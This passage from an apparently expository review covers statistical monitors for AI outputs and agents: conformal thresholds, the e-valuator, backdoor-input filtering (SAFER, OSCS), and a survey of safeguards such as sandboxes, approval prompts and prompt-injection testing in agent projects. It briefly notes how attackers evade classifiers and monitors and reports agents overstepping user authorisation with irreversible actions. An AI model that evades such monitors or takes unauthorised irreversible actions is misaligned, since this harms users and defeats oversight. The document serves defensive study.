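The stricter rule calculates an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate and picks the highest threshold that keeps this bound within the limit. The table uses the exact binomial bound, which allows five flags among 99 answers. If the true rate were 10%, five or fewer flags would occur only 6% of the time, but six or fewer would occur 12% of the time, which is too often for 90% confidence. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious bound, which would allow four flags.

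The second, stricter rule also catches fewer bad answers because its threshold is lower. More data narrows the difference. With 999 acceptable answers, the first rule allows 99 flags and the second allows 87. The second rule needs at least 22 acceptable answers to allow any alarms at a 10% limit, and at least 230 at a 1% limit.

### The e-valuator's sequential test

A single threshold ignores the earlier scores. The e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues built to monitor AI agents and step-by-step reasoning, uses the whole history. At each step it calculates

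$$M_t = \frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{the answer will be wrong})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{the answer will be right})}$$

Suppose each score is either "low" or "high", and steps are independent. Low scores make up 20% of the steps in right answers and 60% in wrong ones. A low score multiplies $M$ by 3, and a high score by 0.5. Starting from 1, the sequence low, high, low, low gives 3, 1.5, 4.5 and 13.5. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is $1/0.1 = 10$, so the alarm sounds at the fourth step.

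In a right answer, $M$ stays the same on average, since $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow. The chance that this gambler ever reaches £10 is at most 10%, however long they play. This result, Ville's inequality, lets the monitor check after every step without knowing how long the answer will be.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so the e-valuator estimates their ratio with a small classifier for each step, trained on calibration data. With an estimated ratio, the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Sadhuka's team therefore recommends a second version, which records the highest $M$ for each right answer in a separate calibration set, then sets the threshold from these values with the binomial rule.

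The difference was clear on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarm rate | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the uncorrected score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the $1/\varepsilon$ threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Single calibrated threshold on the score | 12% | 36% |

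The method in the last row is similar to the stricter monitor that Schirmer's team later tested, and here it is much weaker than the e-valuator. Its false alarm rate was also less than a third of the allowed limit. One possible cause is that some of the scores in these experiments were probabilities that a language model wrote out as text. If the model writes only a few different values, such as 0.8 and 0.9, moving the threshold past one of them flags many answers at once, so the threshold has to be set where the false alarm rate is below the limit.

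### Results on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues compared both of their thresholds with both versions of the e-valuator. All four monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

| Test | One step | Score | What counts as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | A step in the solution | A 7B Qwen model trained to score mathematical steps | A wrong final answer |
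| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | A turn | Llama Guard's probability of "safe" | An attack rated successful |
| FineHarm | A token | The 1.5B monitor from Li and colleagues | A harmful answer |

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the MATH problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The false alarm rates stayed within their limits, except that the e-valuator version that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers. That version caught the most wrong answers at strict limits, partly because it raised more false alarms than the limits allowed. The classifiers had few correct Mistral solutions to learn from, which may have made their estimates worse.

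The calibrated e-valuator and the stricter single threshold caught similar shares of wrong MATH answers, and the single threshold whose guarantee holds on average caught more than the stricter one. Both single thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through the solution, and the e-valuators raised theirs much later. This gap may be partly because the average delay covers only caught answers, so catching additional errors near the end lengthens it. Sadhuka's team reported that the e-valuator stopped failed MATH runs earlier than the other methods did, after an average of 5.5 steps compared with at least 6.8. Their average appears to cover all failed runs, which would favour a monitor that catches more of them.

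On the red-teaming conversations, the share of successful attacks caught levelled off below 80%, with the calibrated e-valuator ahead. The single thresholds led on FineHarm, where the share caught was close to 100%. Both tests used the same monitoring rules and differed mainly in the scores those rules were applied to. The red-teaming scores came from Llama Guard, which, unlike the FineHarm monitor, was not trained for this kind of online check.

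The choice of score also mattered more than the choice of rule on MATH. The team replaced the trained step scorer with Mistral's own token probabilities, which need almost no extra computation, and scored each step by its least likely token. At a false alarm limit near 30%, the monitors with the trained scorer caught over 90% of the wrong answers, and those with token probabilities caught about half. Random alarms at that rate would catch 30%, so token probabilities gave only about a third of the trained scorer's improvement over random alarms. However, the trained scorer has 7 billion parameters, about as many as Mistral, so using it roughly doubles the size of the system.

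### Limiting missed detections instead

An operator who cares more about harm than interruptions can limit the rate of missed detections instead of false alarms. With $n_0$ bad calibration answers, the operator picks the lowest threshold that misses $k$ of them, where $(k+1)/(n_0+1)$ is within the limit. When Schirmer and colleagues did this on MATH, the missed detection rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

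False alarms were more common for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer's team connects this with Claude's larger share of correct answers, but the false alarm rate is measured only over correct answers, so having more of them doesn't directly raise it. Claude's rarer mistakes may get scores closer to those of its correct answers. There were also fewer mistakes to calibrate on, so the formula sets a more conservative threshold.

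Under this guarantee, an alarm on the last step counts as a success even if the user has already read the harmful part. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses a stricter definition for conversations with several turns. Its calibration examples are malicious conversations with the first unsafe reply marked, and an alarm counts only if it stops that reply from reaching the user. The software therefore has to check each reply before showing it.

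### Traffic, labels and scores that weaken the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers. Longer answers alone can break this assumption. Suppose the operator calibrates on 500-token answers with a 10% limit on the false alarm rate, and errors are independent. A 3,000-token answer has six times as many chances to trigger a false alarm, so the rate rises to 47%.

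Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how a change in traffic affects detectors of jailbreak prompts. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false alarm rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was monitoring. With the 200 prompts they used for calibration, chance alone would rarely push the rate above 9%. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to 5%, but the detectors then missed some kinds of attack much more often than their high AUCs would suggest.

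Malicious users deliberately change the traffic. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The paper's method keeps recalibrating during use, and its guarantee held on the rewritten prompts, but at a higher cost. Zhang and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacks by randomly chosen teams of hired testers. The guarantee would then cover attackers like those teams, but not someone who has studied the finished defence. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which applies similar limits to reasoning models, acknowledges that "distribution shift tends to break all guarantees".

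Even when the overall mix of traffic stays the same, some users can face a much higher false alarm rate than the average. If 90% of acceptable answers are on everyday subjects and have a false alarm rate of 5%, the other 10% could have a rate of 55% and the overall rate would still be 10%. Such differences can make the guarantee fail when the mix changes. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested a detector of AI-generated images with thresholds meant to limit the share of fakes among accepted images. The share never exceeded the limit when the new images included output from at most one of the three hardest image generators, and always exceeded it when they included output from all three.

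If the operator limits false alarms, bad answers wrongly labelled "acceptable" can make the monitor miss more bad answers. Suppose five of the 99 "acceptable" calibration answers are really bad and have very low scores. They use up five of the nine permitted flags, so the threshold drops. If the operator limits missed detections instead, good answers labelled as bad push the threshold up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when one item in 1,000 breaks a policy, a labelling model that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest will be wrong in about half of its positive labels. A monitor calibrated on those labels to miss at most 10% would have to flag at least 80% of the mislabelled good answers, even if its scores were perfect. Most of these answers would be borderline, since the paper finds that such labelling errors rarely involve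 plainly harmless content.

The guarantee still holds when the score is weak, but it may be worthless. Random scores can meet a 10% limit on false alarms, but they would catch only about 10% of the bad answers. Some of the detectors that Zhou and Wang tested on machine sounds had AUCs of at most 0.65. At strict limits, the properly corrected thresholds accepted almost nothing. Thresholds without a correction accepted more but broke their limits in 20% to 68% of tests.

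### When bad answers are rare

A guaranteed false alarm rate doesn't tell the operator how many alarms will be correct. If a share $p$ of answers is bad, and the check catches a share $R$ of them and flags a share $F$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

If one answer in 1,000 is bad, then 100,000 answers contain 100 bad ones. A check that catches 95% of bad answers and flags 5% of good ones would flag 95 of these, along with 4,995 good answers, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The table compares it with a check that catches the same share of bad answers but flags only 0.1% of good ones.

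| Share of answers that are bad | Correct flags, 5% false alarms | Correct flags, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

Published detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Despite its AUC of 0.88, the detector raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one when the threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of alarms would be correct. The detector also flagged harmless cases at different rates, from 12% of ordinary ones to 39% of those chosen to be difficult.

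*HALLMARK* (2026) finds a similar result for language models that detect invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms, and even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each correct flag. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases end in misconduct. No model it tested caught at least 75% of these cases while also getting at least 70% of its flags right.

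An operator who wants half of all alarms to be correct when one answer in 1,000 is bad needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Conformal risk control can keep the rate to that limit, but it needs at least 999 acceptable calibration answers, or 2,302 for 90% confidence. Acceptable answers are easy to find, but the score must still separate good answers from bad ones well enough to catch any bad answers at that threshold.

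A limit on missed detections is harder to calibrate because it requires examples of bad answers. A 5% limit needs at least 19. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, finding that many in random traffic would mean labelling about 19,000 answers. Hired attackers can supply them faster, but their attacks may not resemble real attacks.

### Limiting malicious inputs without malicious examples

*OSCS* (Zirui Hu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work without malicious examples. It uses an existing detector's scores to decide whether to accept each input as it arrives. It estimates how likely the input is to be malicious by comparing the scores of clean inputs with those in live traffic. If a score is much more common in live traffic than among clean inputs, malicious inputs probably account for the excess.

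The same group sets out the calculation for a fixed batch of inputs in *SAFER* (2026). The probability that an input with score $w$ is clean is

$$L(w) = \frac{\pi\,\rho_{\text{clean}}(w)}{\rho_{\text{all}}(w)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of clean inputs in the traffic, and the two $\rho$ terms measure how common the score is among clean inputs and in all traffic. If 90% of traffic is clean and these values are 0.2 and 0.3 at some score, $L$ is 0.6, so an input with that score has a 40% chance of being malicious.

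SAFER accepts inputs from least to most likely to be malicious, for as long as the average chance of being malicious among accepted inputs stays within the limit. With a limit of 10% and three inputs whose chances are 1%, 5% and 40%, it accepts only the first two, which average 3%, because adding the third would raise the average to about 15%. OSCS updates its estimate of the traffic with each new input, so it doesn't have to wait for a batch.

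The operator doesn't know $\pi$ either. SAFER estimates it from the inputs that look most typical of clean ones. If 10% of clean inputs should fall in this group, and 80 of 1,000 inputs in the traffic do, then about 800 of the 1,000 are clean. This assumes that no malicious input looks that typical. An attacker could violate this assumption by imitating ordinary requests.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of conformal risk control, which holds for any number of calibration answers. Hu and colleagues prove only that OSCS exceeds its limit by at most a small error, which shrinks as more data arrives. In SAFER's tests on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, 20% of the inputs contained a trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker had trained into the model. With a limit of 10%, the average result exceeded the limit in 13 of 48 combinations of model, dataset, attack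 and score, by at most 1.7 percentage points. The OSCS code runs the same backdoor attacks on the same two models, and the OSCS paper also reports tests on jailbreaks.

SAFER formally defines the "false acceptance rate" as the share of accepted inputs that are malicious, not the share of malicious inputs that are accepted, and OSCS appears to use the same measure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs are malicious. A check that accepts all 800 clean inputs and 88 malicious ones meets a 10% limit, although it accepts 44% of the attacks. If only one input in 1,000 is malicious, a check that accepts everything meets even a 1% limit.

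## What 157 agent projects check in practice

Most of the checks described so far stop or withhold text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages, so if a check raises an alarm late, the action may already be complete. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined how the developers of 157 open-source agents deal with this problem in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*.

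### Why the check has to come before the action

Suppose a museum employee asks an agent to email a caption about *Frankenstein* to 300 journalists and then delete the old drafts. The caption gives the novel's publication year as 1820 instead of 1818. The agent sends it, then deletes a folder that also holds the only copy of the curator's notes.

If a chatbot had written the caption, the employee could have corrected the year before anyone else saw it. The agent has already sent its email to 300 inboxes and can't unsend it, though a second email can correct the mistake. The museum can recover the lost notes only if it keeps backups.

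The model acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as "delete" and the location of a folder. The surrounding software then carries out the call. The last chance to prevent the deletion is just before the software does this. At that point the call is complete and can be checked in full, even though the agent's task is unfinished.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully undoing an action. There must be a complete record of how things were before, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a file can meet all three if there is a backup. Sending an email to outsiders always fails the third. Even restoring a file from a backup can do damage, because it erases anything a colleague has added since the backup was made.

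The pair sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes of reversibility. The safest class is mainly for tools that only read information. Of the 203 tools outside it, 115 were in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts made with help from AI, and each reflects the broadest thing the tool can do. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Most of the others moved to a less reversible class.

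### How the study worked

Dai's team searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", and added projects from curated lists. A repeat of the searches in May 2026 returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. The team kept projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Each project also had to use a language model, contain something a user could run or install, and let the model take at least one kind of action. Of the 157 remaining projects, 72 were agents for writing or maintaining software.

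Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded what they found in four layers:

- Execution surfaces are the routes through which an agent can act, such as a command line or a browser.
- Safeguards are controls on those actions, such as approval prompts.
- Testing artifacts include ordinary software tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks.
- Risk scenarios are chains of events that could end in a sensitive action, such as a web page whose text leads the agent to run a command.

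The reviewers had to support every label with something in the repository, the project's public collection of files. They developed the labels as they went, by writing cards about recurring behaviour and grouping the cards. Automated searches and a language model helped find candidates, which people then verified. The team did not measure how often two reviewers would independently choose the same label, so it is unclear how much the counts depend on individual judgement. The risk scenarios are situations that need review, and the team did not confirm that anyone could exploit them.

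### What the agents can do, and what limits them

Nearly all the projects give the model several powerful routes. The percentages below are shares of the projects with that route.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Approval or authorisation | A more specific safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside networks and services | 156 | 92% | Rules on permitted actions: 65% |
| Passwords and access keys | 155 | 92% | Protecting or hiding secrets: 64% |
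| Files | 153 | – | Sandboxing: 70% |
| Commands on the computer | 148 | 93% | Sandboxing: 70% |
| A web browser | 119 | 92% | Limits on which sites it can use: 73% |

A sandbox isolates an agent's commands and file changes from the rest of the computer. About 30% of the projects that can run commands have no visible sandbox, and 36% of those that handle access keys have no visible protection for the keys.

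Approval looks almost universal under a broad definition that includes both prompts asking a person to confirm an action and login tokens that keep strangers out of an interface. A login token won't stop an agent that already has access from deleting the wrong folder.

The counts are also for whole projects, so a project can count as protected even if one of its routes is not. In 123 projects, the reviewers recorded that an action checked in one mode might be reachable through another, such as one that runs unattended. In one project, hexstrike-ai, a route that required no login could reach the computer's command line, and the reviewers found no sandbox.

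### Safeguards without matching tests

| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Tests aimed at security or safety | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (50%) |
| Tests of prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 (5%) |

At least 143 projects have some form of approval or authorisation, but only 95 have tests aimed at security or safety, so at least 48 have the safeguard without any such test. The number that don't test the safeguard itself is probably higher, because a project might test whether it hides passwords but not whether its approval prompt appears.

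The widest gap concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page, file or email. The reviewers found 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action, 39 of which had some form of approval or authorisation. They report that 97.8% of affected projects lacked tests for such attacks, which fits 44 of the 45. If so, seven of the eight projects with such tests are not among the 45. The reviewers may well have undercounted the projects at risk, since 119 projects can use a browser and web pages are an obvious source of planted instructions.

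Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when someone removes the safeguard. For the museum's agent, a test could request the deletion of a folder and pass only if the software asks for approval first. Some projects already come close. Browser Use, which lets models operate a web browser, tests that forbidden sites stay blocked even when login text in the address disguises them.

Having such tests doesn't mean that a project is well tested overall. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) inserted small artificial faults into the code that handles model output in ten large agent projects. The existing tests caught 34% of these faults on average, and 25% in Browser Use.

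Xiong's team also sampled 700 points at which this code makes a decision. The tests tried every outcome at only 26% of these points. They did best on policy guards, which decide whether an action is allowed, trying every outcome at 15 of 30. The team suggests that guards are easier to test because a developer can replace the real policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny". But such a test shows only that the software obeys a refusal, and the real policy could still allow the wrong actions.

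Developers tend to test the predictable parts of an agent. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*. Over 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, under 5% into the model's planning and about 1% into prompts. This is partly sensible, since a delete function is much easier to test than a model's choice of folder. But testing the delete function would not have prevented the failure in the museum example, because that function worked correctly.

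Testing was even less visible a few years ago. For their 2024 review, Hudson and colleagues searched 11,344 threads from a Reddit forum about language models, dating from March 2023 to January 2024, and found testing terms in only about 0.8%. Users who discussed testing often invented their own methods. One ran every combination of chosen prompts, models and settings, then rated the outputs by hand on a four-point scale. None of the threads mentioned DeepEval, a tool for testing language models, and Hasan's team later found that developers still seldom used such methods. The 0.8% can't be compared with the 87% of agent projects that have ordinary tests, because forum posts and code repositories measure different things. The older discussions were mainly about the quality of the text, while an agent's developer also has to test what the software does with it.

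### Whether approval prompts stop dangerous actions

The most common safeguard in Dai's study can fail even when the software works as designed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of approval prompts.

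Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that is now the default for many customers. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Most other tool calls go to a classifier, which quickly decides whether to allow or block the call and reasons at length only if that first decision is to block. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions.

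When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software normally prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one more attempt.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which the company treated as harmless, and the check blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It might likewise detect that deleting the museum's folder is permanent, but treat "clear out the old drafts" as permission.

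The automatic check blocked 89% of the commands that the paid testers saw. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than the 52 real actions. Anthropic sells the product it tested and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Requiring approval only for actions that people can't fully undo may still produce frequent prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded agent runs, treating any message or web request to an unapproved destination as irreversible once the agent had read data. The rule would have triggered about 1.6 approval prompts per harmless run. It would also have triggered a prompt before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. Nobody saw these prompts, so the replay can't show how many attacks a user would have refused.

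Some users want agents to ask more often. Among the complaints analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 276 concerned agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking, and 81 concerned agents that asked unnecessarily. People are probably more likely to report a deleted file than a needless question, so these numbers don't measure how often each problem occurs.

### What a public repository leaves out

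Dai's team could not count any guard models that companies run on their own servers or any unpublished settings that restrict their agents. Its sample also leans towards coding and browser agents, and commercial developers may work differently.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on commercial practice, from interviews with 20 teams and survey responses about 86 agents in regular or trial use. Of the agents whose developers answered the relevant questions, 74% relied on people to check results and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Many participants came through the researchers' own networks. The data are also from 2025, and products such as Claude Code now run for much longer without asking the user.

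Several interviewed teams reduced the need for checks by limiting what the agent could do. One agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the systems. It can still identify the wrong component as the cause, but an engineer can reject the report before anyone acts on it.

Other tasks require the agent to make changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt can't make an irreversible action easier to undo, so developers have to change the tools. The museum could have its software hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and move deleted files to a recovery folder. If a check flagged a mistake a minute after the agent acted, there would still be time to cancel the email or restore the file.
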